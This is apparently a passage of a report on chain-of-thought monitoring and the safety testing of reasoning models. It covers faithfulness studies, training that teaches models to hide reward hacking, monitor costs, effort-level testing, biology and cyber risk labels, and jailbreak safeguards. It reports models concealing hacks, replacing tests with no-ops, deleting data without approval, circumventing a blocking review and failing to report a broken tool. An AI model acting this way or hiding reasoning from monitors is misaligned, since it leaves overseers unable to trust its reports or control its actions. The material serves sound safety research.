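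The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could make ChatGPT too cautious with someone who isn't in danger, but in OpenAI's tests of everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes. This design does some of the reasoning about safety in the background, so a person in crisis can benefit from it without pressing Think.

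## What the written reasoning tells users and safety monitors

A model's chain of thought often shows how it reached an answer, including when it guessed or took a shortcut, but it can omit something that changed the answer. Most chat products show users only a summary, while the company can scan the full text for problems. This scanning usually works better on longer chains. But if training penalizes a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model can learn to leave out the evidence and keep misbehaving.

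### What the model writes and what users see

A model that uses extended reasoning first writes a raw chain of thought. In most products, another model then summarizes it for the user. The company can also keep the raw text on its servers and have a monitor, usually another language model, check it for signs of misbehavior.

OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* explains that developers pay for thinking tokens but can't see them, though they can request a summary. OpenAI also offers the reasoning in encrypted form, which a developer's software can send back with the next message so that the model can build on it. The developer can't read this version either, so a business that builds a customer assistant on an OpenAI model has to rely on OpenAI to monitor the full reasoning.

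When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, it explained why it hid the model's reasoning from users. It wanted the model to write freely so that the company could look for signs of manipulation, and it didn't want to show users text that it hadn't trained the model to keep within its policies. It also mentioned competitive advantage, since rivals can train their own models on a visible chain of thought. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, called it frustrating that developers pay for tokens they never see.

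Anthropic showed the raw chain of thought when it introduced extended thinking with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but switched to summaries with Claude 4, giving "preventing misuse" as a reason. According to Anthropic's newer documentation, developers never see the raw text, and many models return no reasoning text by default. *Building with extended thinking* lists Claude Mythos Preview among them. Customers pay for all the thinking tokens whether the reasoning is summarized or omitted.

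Google replaced raw reasoning with summaries in its developer tools in 2025, saying that a structured format is easier to understand and debug. DeepSeek showed the full chain of thought when it released R1. The company had little reason to hide the reasoning, because anyone who downloads the model can read every token it generates.

OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, reports in its guide *Reasoning Tokens* that most models return their reasoning but OpenAI's o-series doesn't. The returned text can be a summary of the reasoning, as it is with Claude.

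A summary of the model's reasoning can leave out the most useful part, such as a remark that the model couldn't open a file and would guess its contents. Suppose the model mentions an important problem in its chain of thought 60% of the time, and the summary keeps 80% of those mentions. A user who reads only the summary then learns of the problem 48% of the time.

### Testing whether the reasoning is faithful

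Faithfulness is the degree to which the chain of thought describes what produced the answer. Nobody can directly compare the text with everything that happened inside the network, so researchers change one thing that affects the answer and check whether the chain of thought includes it.

Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, first without help and then with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, it probably used the hint, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. If 200 of a model's answers switch to the hinted option and 50 of those chains mention the hint, the faithfulness score is 25%. Some answers would have switched by chance, so researchers estimate how many from the switches to options that weren't hinted at. If 10 of the 200 switches were due to chance, the score rises to 50 out of 190, or 26%.

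Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hints in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. A user would especially want to know about some of these hints, such as a message that the model had obtained the answer through unauthorized access. The chains that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out to be brief.

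A model can copy the letter C from a hint without writing anything about it, so these low scores don't mean that three quarters of a typical chain of thought is false. When METR later repeated the test with hints that took several steps to work out, the models almost always wrote those steps down, because it is hard for a model to leave out a calculation that it can only do in writing.

A chain of thought is therefore better evidence about a complicated plan than about a simple bias. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to confirm that the landlord owes them the deposit. The model may agree mainly because the tenant expects it to, yet discuss only the law in its reasoning. Reading that reasoning wouldn't reveal the bias, but asking the question again from the landlord's side might.

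OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) measured how well a monitor can detect specific behavior from what a model writes. Its score multiplies the share of real cases the monitor caught by the share of other cases it correctly cleared. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% gets 0.72, while one that flags everything gets zero. Longer chains of thought generally gave higher scores. A small model at high effort could perform as well as a larger model at low effort and be easier to monitor, though it used more computing. OpenAI's Think button also gives a small model more time, so it may make free users' answers easier to monitor, but the study predates GPT-5.6 Luna.

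Monitoring has already been useful on ordinary chats. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it reported signs of deception in 2.1% of the thinking model's responses to a sample of conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, compared with 4.8% for o3. Such signs include a model telling a user it did something when its reasoning shows it didn't. The monitor can make mistakes, and it misses deception that doesn't show in the text, so the true rates may be higher or lower.

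### What happens when training penalizes the reasoning

If a monitor can recognize bad intentions in a chain of thought, a developer might want to penalize the model for writing them. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) tested this on coding tasks that allowed reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The monitor, GPT-4o, caught far more hacks when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. The model often wrote phrases like "Let's hack" in its reasoning.

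When the researchers lowered the model's score for thoughts about cheating, it cheated less and completed more tasks properly, but the monitor missed nearly all the cheating that remained. In one example, the model wrote at length about possible causes of a bug, then replaced the test with a line that did nothing. The monitor could see only the reasoning, and one that also read the code might have caught that case.

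Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a similar effect in a small training run that didn't produce Argon or any other released model. A penalty meant for reward hacking had accidentally applied to the chain of thought too. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while hacking-related words became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

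If those signs fairly measure how often the model cheated, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, even though on this estimate it rose by about a quarter.

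In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the model's thoughts, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, though one small run can't show how large the effect would be in a commercial model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

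Other companies have made the same mistake while training models they released. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 mini, GPT-5.4 mini, and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. One of these, GPT-5.2 Instant, had been the default for free users. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the scoring system while training Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

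Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, also reviewed OpenAI's evidence before publication. Its report, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees with OpenAI. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and the models remained about as easy to monitor. The reviewer wrote that these findings removed about 80% of the extra concern raised by the accidental grading.

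Training could still suppress something too rare to show up in these measurements. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. If the model had mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those, that would be only 15 of every million attempts overall. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The penalty could then have taught the model to stop mentioning the goal without changing much else. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the accident suppressed this or something similarly concerning.

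### Showing tidy reasoning to the public

A company that displays reasoning to the public wants it to be polite, readable and free of harmful material. The results from OpenAI and Google suggest that it shouldn't train the model to write chains of thought that meet these standards. A model that learns to leave out rude remarks might also learn to leave out the fact that it made up a source. In 2025, OpenAI recommended leaving the raw text alone and having a separate model summarize or clean it for users. This preserves the original reasoning for the company, but users still can't check what the summary left out.

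Even this separation may not fully protect the raw text, because the same network writes the reasoning and the answer. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports an experiment with puzzles about objects that activate a detector. The researchers penalized a model for using the word "detector" in its answer and tested whether it also used the word less in its chain of thought, which was not penalized. As the title indicates, training on answers alone can make the reasoning less informative. Every chatbot developer trains the final answer to be polite and safe, so none can fully avoid this risk.

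Other training choices may matter too. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks despite instructions not to. In one run, the reasoning matched what the model did, and in the other it didn't. The mismatch appeared in the run with a KL penalty, which changes the training score to

reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

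KL measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from their starting values, and β sets the size of the penalty for that change. One possible explanation is that the starting model rarely writes about planning to cheat, so the penalty discourages such text. But two runs are too few to show that this happens generally.

Developers may be able to repair some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output, as measured by mutual information. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model gets no practice at satisfying one. It improved monitorability in all three test models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative. It also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models with undamaged reasoning.

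### Why newer models may be harder to monitor

Written reasoning is more useful to a monitor when the model needs to write it down and can't easily control what it writes. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that current models had little of this control. Cheng wrote in October that Gemini models generally had more of it than OpenAI's, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more than any current model. The test for this control didn't exist when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, so nobody knew this at the time.

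Both conditions are likely to weaken, according to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Models that are better at predicting text can solve more problems without writing anything first, and some changes to a network's design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can also give a model more control over its reasoning. OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought, though it calls its two measures imperfect.

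This concern has already come up with GPT-6 Astra. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported in September that a technique that improved the model's performance also makes it reveal less of its thinking. The article's keywords include "recurrent depth", a design in which text passes through the same layers several times before the model writes each token. This design lets a model do more of its computation without producing text that people can read.

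Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, notes that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. Outsiders would then have less evidence for checking a company's safety claims. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak and colleagues at several AI companies and institutes called monitoring models' written reasoning imperfect and fragile but worth preserving, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote that paper, and that the EU's code of practice has developers report on monitorability to the AI Office.

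It is unclear whether the Luna models that free users get use the same technique as Astra.

### Whether visible reasoning helps users

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people to judge how likely models' answers were to be correct. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

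*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 participants in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response gave sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. A summary that leaves out contradictions could therefore remove one of the few clues people use to catch errors.

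Suppose 15 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong, and a user accepts 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. If visible reasoning raises these rates to 90% and 65%, the user accepts about eight or nine more right answers and two more wrong ones. That is a good trade for film recommendations, but it can be a bad one for doses of medicine. (The rates are made up.)

Both studies tested explanations in the answer. A raw chain of thought may affect people differently because it contains more doubt and abandoned attempts. Raw chains are also hard to interpret. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), Mosh Levy and colleagues asked people which earlier step in a chain had influenced a later one. The researchers had measured this influence by changing steps and observing the effect. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from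 guessing.

A user can still check a sum, a quotation or a source that appears in the reasoning. But a minute of thinking and a tidy set of steps are weak evidence that the answer is right, especially for facts the model could have looked up and didn't.

### Private details in the reasoning

Suppose a chatbot that manages someone's calendar knows that they have a hospital appointment on Thursday. If a colleague asks to meet that day, the chatbot should reply that Thursday isn't possible, without giving the reason. Its chain of thought may well mention the hospital while working out that it shouldn't tell the colleague. (This is a made-up example.)

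Tommaso Green and colleagues tested models in situations of this kind in *Leaky Thoughts* (2025). The models' reasoning often contained sensitive data about the user, which sometimes slipped into the answer. When the models reasoned for longer, their final answers became more cautious, but their reasoning repeated more private details. Extended reasoning can therefore protect privacy if the chain of thought stays hidden, but harm it if the reasoning becomes visible.

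The risk is smaller in an ordinary chat, where the only reader is usually the person who supplied the details. It grows when people share a conversation, or when an assistant deals with others on someone's behalf. Keeping the raw text for monitoring creates another copy of the private details, which staff or an intruder could read. A company can reduce this risk by masking names, limiting access and deleting text that the monitor hasn't flagged, but investigators can't use the deleted text later.

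### What it costs to scan every thinking token

A monitor mostly reads, and reading is cheaper than writing because a model can process many existing tokens in parallel. GPT-5.6 Luna's list price is $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written. Suppose a second copy of Luna reads the L thinking tokens, the 100-token question, the 300-token reply and 500 tokens of instructions, then writes a 50-token verdict. In dollars, the scan costs

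(0.20 × (L + 900) + 1.20 × 50) / 1,000,000

| Thinking tokens | Price of the answer | Price of the scan | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $0.0010 | $0.0003 | 35% |
| 5,000 | $0.0064 | $0.0012 | 19% |
| 28,000 | $0.0340 | $0.0058 | 17% |

The added cost approaches one sixth for very long chains, because Luna's price for reading is one sixth of its price for writing. For the assumed 100 million long answers a day, scanning would add about $124,000 to a daily bill of about $638,000 at list prices.

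The cost of monitoring can vary greatly with the choice of monitor. If the monitor writes 1,000 thinking tokens before its verdict, the price of scanning a 5,000-token chain roughly doubles. A monitor priced ten times as high would cost almost twice as much as the answer. A company could have the cheap monitor read everything and send the most suspicious 1% to the expensive one, which would raise the added cost only from 19% to about 21% of the answer's cost. But the expensive monitor would not check the cases that the cheap one missed.

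Checking the alarms could cost about as much as the scanning. If the monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless answers, it would raise about 100,000 false alarms a day. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours, a full day's work for more than 400 people. At $30 an hour, that would cost about $100,000 a day.

If the company finishes the scan before showing an answer, every user waits longer, including the vast majority who asked something harmless. Scanning afterwards avoids the delay, but a user may act on a bad answer before the monitor flags it.

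## How models with many thinking levels are tested before public release

A model with six effort levels can perform very differently from one level to another, so a safety test at one level may not apply to the other five. In Artificial Analysis' tests, GPT-5.6 Luna scored more than twice as high at max effort as without reasoning, but took about two minutes to start its answer. For the models that reached ChatGPT in August 2026, OpenAI tested safety behavior at the lowest level and dangerous abilities at the highest, so its system card has no results for safety behavior when a free user presses Think.

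### Ability as a function of spending

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers the July versions of Sol, Terra and Luna, plots many results as curves of score against reasoning effort. Single scores can mislead when models use different numbers of tokens. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 30.3% at best and its successor, GPT-6 Sol, reached 22.1%. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol used substantially more tokens to reach its score, and GPT-6 Sol scored higher at similar token counts.

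Buyers and regulators still want single numbers, and there are several ways to get one from a curve. Let s_A(x) be the score a model reaches with x dollars of computing, and s_H(x) the score a skilled person reaches when paid x dollars. In a made-up example, let

s_A(x) = 20 × log₁₀(x) and s_H(x) = 0.04 × x

The model is far ahead on small budgets, but its gains shrink while the person keeps improving steadily.

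| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed budget | What the model scores with a given amount | 40 points for $100 |
| Budget for a fixed score | The least it must spend to reach a given score | $1,000 for 60 points |
| Return to spending | Points gained when the budget grows by a given factor | 20 points per tenfold increase |
| Human-equivalent budget | What a person would need to match the model's score | $1,000 to match the model's $100 run |
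| Relative cost | Human cost divided by model cost at the same score | 10 at 40 points, 1.5 at 60 points |
| Largest saving | The biggest gap between human and model cost at any score | About $950, at 47 points |
| Expenditure horizon | The largest budget at which the model still matches a person | About $1,600 |

The measures can give very different impressions of the same model. The claim that it is "ten times cheaper than a person" is true here at 40 points but badly wrong at 60.

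METR's time horizon is simpler still, because it records only a pass or a fail for each task. Anthropic uses a similar method in its system card for Claude Opus 5. On some AI research tasks, the model passes if it beats the result a person reached in a fixed time, such as 8 or 40 hours. This requires only one human result per task instead of a curve of human results over time, but it doesn't measure how much the model would have gained from a larger budget.

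Many testers raise the budget until the score stops rising and report the plateau. This works well for school mathematics, but a curve like the one in the example never flattens, so the reported score depends on where the tester stopped raising the budget.

Testers can get a different curve from separate runs with different budgets than from checking a model's progress during one long run, because the budget can affect how the model plans its work. Cutting off a max-effort chain after 2,000 tokens therefore doesn't show how the model performs at medium effort.

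### Safety at the lowest level, danger at the highest

OpenAI justifies testing safety at the lowest setting by saying that this captures the vast majority of usage. That reasoning is sound for estimating total harm. Suppose that on some kind of difficult message, 1% of default replies and 2% of Think replies are unsafe, and people use Think for 3% of such messages. The overall rate is then 1.03%, almost the same as the rate measured at the default level. But people who use Think face twice the measured risk, and they are probably asking about things that matter to them.

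Cost may be another reason. Running Artificial Analysis' tests on Luna at all six levels cost 30 times as much as running them only without reasoning. But OpenAI could run the full test at the lowest level and a random tenth of the prompts at the highest. If that sample had 100 prompts and the true failure rate were 10%, the standard error would be three percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large change. The extra testing would be a small expense for OpenAI, which used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

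More results would also mean more false alarms. Six levels and eight categories of unsafe content give 48 comparisons with the previous model. If OpenAI applied the 10% significance level it uses in some of its other safety comparisons, about five of the 48 would look significant by chance if nothing had changed. OpenAI could correct for this, or repeat the test when a result is surprising.

The best argument for the rule of testing at the lowest setting would be that this setting is the least safe, so the published scores would show the worst case. The experiments on o1 support this for jailbreaks. Their results don't extend to people in distress, since GPT-5.1 Thinking did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant on mental health and emotional reliance.

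High effort can also cause problems when a model acts as an agent. In simulated internal coding work, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users had authorized more often than GPT-5.5, for example by deleting data without approval. OpenAI suspects this is partly due to the model's greater persistence at the highest reasoning efforts, which its own staff use widely. METR found that Sol cheated so often on its software tasks that METR didn't consider the resulting time horizon a robust measurement.

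OpenAI has since published some behavioral tests at maximum effort. In one, a second model called Auto-review blocked a command and told the agent not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 7.3% of runs and GPT-5.6 Luna in 4.3%. In another, the search tool was broken, and Sol failed to mention this in 77.8% of its final answers. The second failure could easily affect a chat user who presses Think on a question about current prices. Both tests use difficult cases, so the rates don't describe everyday use.

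Testing dangerous abilities at maximum effort, the other half of the rule, is easier to defend, because an attacker will choose the most useful setting and a company that tested only the default could miss an ability that appears at higher levels. OpenAI calls the result an upper bound in the card's introduction and a lower bound in its section on capabilities. Both can be right, because the result is roughly the most a user can get by changing the setting, but better software around the model, further training or longer runs could increase the model's abilities.

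### What the older cards showed

OpenAI used to have separate fast and thinking models, with separate test results. In its card for GPT-5, OpenAI treated the thinking model as having High capability in biology, a label explained below. The November 2025 card for GPT-5.1 compared Instant and Thinking side by side. OpenAI found that Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on harassment, hateful language and sexual content, and worse on self-harm prompts that included images. Instant improved on the August version of GPT-5 Instant in every category of the main safety test, so a card that covered only Instant would have missed the decline in Thinking.

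In 2026, OpenAI published separate system cards for a thinking model (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026) and for GPT-5.5 Instant. Then, in August, a slider put quick and slow answers on the same model, and the two sets of safety results became one. This made the product simpler for users, but outsiders can no longer compare the two.

In August, 7.0% of Luna's responses to prompts with extremist images were unsafe, compared with 1.8% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI gives this change low statistical significance, and its card doesn't show whether Think would reduce the share of unsafe responses. A larger decline in safety came in October. *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that the new version of GPT-6 Luna scored 0.734 on a test of whether it avoids fostering emotional reliance in teenagers, down from 0.927 for GPT-5.6 Luna, which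 it replaced. If OpenAI followed the August rule again, that result covers only default chats.

Other companies have reported on thinking levels separately. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, listed refusals of harmful requests separately for standard and extended thinking. Google published a separate model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025. Both cards are more than a year old, and the companies may have changed their practice since.

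A company could also test each model on the mix of levels that people use. OpenAI does this in its deployment simulations, at least when it checks how often a model reasons about being graded. It takes past conversations, has the new model rewrite the last reply and counts the problems. OpenAI predicted this way that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. The method is realistic and gives a good estimate of total harm, but like a test at the default level, an average over all levels can hide a problem at a rarely used level. OpenAI would have to publish the simulated results by level to fix that.

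### Why OpenAI labels its free model High

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for abilities that could lead to severe harm. In biology and chemistry, a model has High capability if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. In cybersecurity, it has High capability if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating the search for useful vulnerabilities. The next level, Critical, covers abilities such as helping an expert develop a new kind of biological threat or breaking into many well-protected systems without human guidance.

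OpenAI gave all three GPT-5.6 models the High label in both areas. It had never before given that label to the smaller, faster members of a model family. Luna, the cheapest model and the one OpenAI chose for free users, has the same labels as the flagship.

In biology, the label is based on four tests of whether a model can answer laboratory questions and find mistakes in experiments. For three of them, OpenAI set the threshold at about the score that one in five experts exceeds.

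| Test | Threshold for High | GPT-5.6 Luna, August | GPT-6 Luna, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | Above | 49.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | Below | 34.9% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 83.0%, counting refusals as right | 69.2% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | Above | 38.6% |

Counting refusals as correct answers keeps a test from underestimating a model that refuses questions it could answer. If a model answers 38 of 60 questions correctly and refuses 10, it scores 63% without the adjustment and 80% with it. Its true ability probably lies between the two, so the adjustment errs on the side of caution by overestimating it.

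GPT-5.6 Luna passed three of the four thresholds and GPT-6 Luna only two, but OpenAI kept the precautionary label. 量子位 reports that OpenAI kept it again for the October versions. In July, OpenAI wrote that two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative, and that laboratory studies with people might eventually change its conclusion.

The evidence for the cybersecurity label is more mixed. In August, Luna passed the High threshold on a set of hacking puzzles but not on CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in real web applications. It passed eight of 13 simulated network attacks, while GPT-5.3 Codex, an older coding model, passed ten. OpenAI counted an attack as passed if at least one of 16 attempts worked. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts would have a 56% chance of passing, so a pass shows that the model can carry out the attack but not that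 it can do so reliably.

### The safeguards around Luna

OpenAI first trains its models to refuse harmful requests. A fast classifier then checks conversations for biological and cybersecurity topics and passes suspicious ones to a second model, which blocks responses it classifies as high-risk. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts that keep making such requests. Vetted researchers and security professionals can apply for access with fewer restrictions.

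Sol and Terra also have activation classifiers, which Luna lacks. These scan the numbers inside the network for warning patterns while the model is writing. When they detect one, the product pauses the answer until a separate check determines whether it is harmful. OpenAI says it matched the safeguards to what each model can do, which is reasonable given Luna's weaker results in cybersecurity, though the difference in ability is smaller in biology. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Luna the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Luna.

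The layers can be strong together even if each misses some cases. Luna's August version responded safely to 93.7% of the most severe biology prompts, and in a separate test the monitoring system caught 94.8% of risky biology content. If the failures were independent, only about one severe prompt in 300 would get past both. In cybersecurity, the monitoring system caught 80.6%. OpenAI doesn't break down the monitoring system's rates by model, so they could be lower for Luna, which has fewer classifiers.

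Safeguard layers don't fail independently when someone searches for a prompt that beats all of them. OpenAI's defense relies on a serious attacker needing many answers, because each request is another chance to block the attacker. A universal jailbreak, which works across many requests, removes most of those chances. The UK's AI Security Institute found such jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its tests of the GPT-5.6 safeguards, often within hours. The institute had information that real attackers lack, including the exact wording of the policy, and OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported. But the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

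In OpenAI's test on a fixed set of jailbreaks, GPT-6 Luna refused 73% of the severe biology prompts, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10%. This gap exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI had chosen prompts designed to beat earlier models. Some of the improvement also comes from refusing more in general. GPT-6 Luna answered 95.8% of harmless biology questions, compared with 98.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

The effort levels leave a gap here as well, because an attacker would want maximum effort and a working jailbreak at the same time. If OpenAI applied its August rule to these refusal tests too, it measured what Luna can do at the highest level and how often Luna refuses at the lowest. The experiments on o1 suggest that refusals of clearly forbidden requests hold up better with more thinking, so the combination may be less dangerous than it sounds, but a published test of jailbreaks at maximum effort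 would be better evidence.

### Whether longer thinking helps a novice more

The risk of misuse depends on uplift, the difference between what a novice can do with the model and without it. If a project has ten steps and a novice has a 70% chance of getting each one right, the chance of completing it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Raising the chance for each step to 80% raises the chance of completion to 11%, so a modest improvement in each answer could matter a great deal. But if one step depends on manual skill and succeeds only 5% of the time even with the model's help, the chance of completion is below 1% in both cases. Better answers therefore help most where the obstacle is knowledge or reasoning.

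The strongest evidence that more computing increases dangerous ability comes from cybersecurity. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), Linus Folkerts and colleagues gave agents between 10 million and 100 million tokens to attack simulated networks. Performance rose with the logarithm of the token budget, with no plateau, and the tenfold increase improved results by up to 59%. Getting this gain required no special skill from the person running the agent. In OpenAI's tests on finding vulnerabilities in web browsers' JavaScript engines, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol performed about equally at similar token counts, but GPT-5.6 Sol continued to higher token counts and reached 79.1%, while GPT-6 Sol stopped at 66.3%.

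These results are weak evidence of what someone could do with the Think button. A hundred million tokens is as much as 20,000 answers with 5,000 thinking tokens each, and the agents could run programs and see what happened. OpenAI expects serious help with cyberattacks to take dozens to hundreds of turns. A novice who gets a longer answer in a chat window uses far fewer tokens and turns.

There is less evidence on biology. Some of OpenAI's questions test obscure practical knowledge, and longer thinking can't supply facts that the model never learned. Others involve working out what went wrong in an experiment, which is closer to the graduate-level science questions on which Luna made most of its gains at low effort. If the same pattern holds, pressing Think could give a novice noticeably better help with troubleshooting. Google also reported in its card for Deep Think that the model had reached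 an early warning level for help with chemical, biological and nuclear threats, which is another reason for caution.

These tests score the model working alone, so none of them measures uplift directly. To measure it, researchers would have to give novices the same harmless laboratory task, with some groups using the model at different effort levels and another using only a search engine. Without such a study, it is reasonable to assume that longer thinking helps novices somewhat, and that how much it helps depends on the step where they are stuck.

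### Training compute thresholds

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce systemic risks, among other duties. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also uses a training threshold, set at 10²⁶ operations.

A model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations falls below the EU threshold whether it answers immediately or thinks for 100,000 tokens first. Luna likewise counts as one model at all six effort levels.

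Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a rapid shift toward inference could undermine such rules. If a hundredfold increase in inference were worth a tenfold increase in training, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the EU threshold, could perform like one trained with five times the threshold. Ord added that the danger would be limited because every answer would require the extra inference, so fewer people could use this ability at once.

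Ord distinguishes inference after release from inference that a developer uses during training, for example when a model thinks at length and a later model learns from the results. The EU rule covers much of the second kind, because the Act's recitals count compute used to improve a model before deployment, including through fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason should therefore count as training compute, but the thinking the model does for users does not.

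Defenders reply that the thresholds are only a first filter. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute should identify models that deserve a closer look, but shouldn't by itself decide what precautions a developer must take. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, while nobody knows in advance how long users will let a model think. The EU Act also lets the European Commission correct mistakes by designating a model below the threshold, based on test results or its number of users, or by changing the threshold itself.

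Inference is also an imperfect substitute for training. In the experiments by Hariri and colleagues, many problems remained unsolved after 80 attempts each. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), by Jessica McFadyen and colleagues, attributes the gains of newer models mainly to solving more kinds of tasks and solving them more reliably, rather than to using tokens more efficiently. If a small model can't do a task with any amount of inference, a training threshold still separates it from a larger model that can.

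Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, makes this defense less convincing. OpenAI gave it the same High labels as the largest model because it based the labels on test results instead of size. A regulator could also use test results and require tests at a stated budget. The choice of budget would matter, because where scores keep rising with spending, the same model could fall below the danger threshold at $100 per task and exceed it at $10,000.
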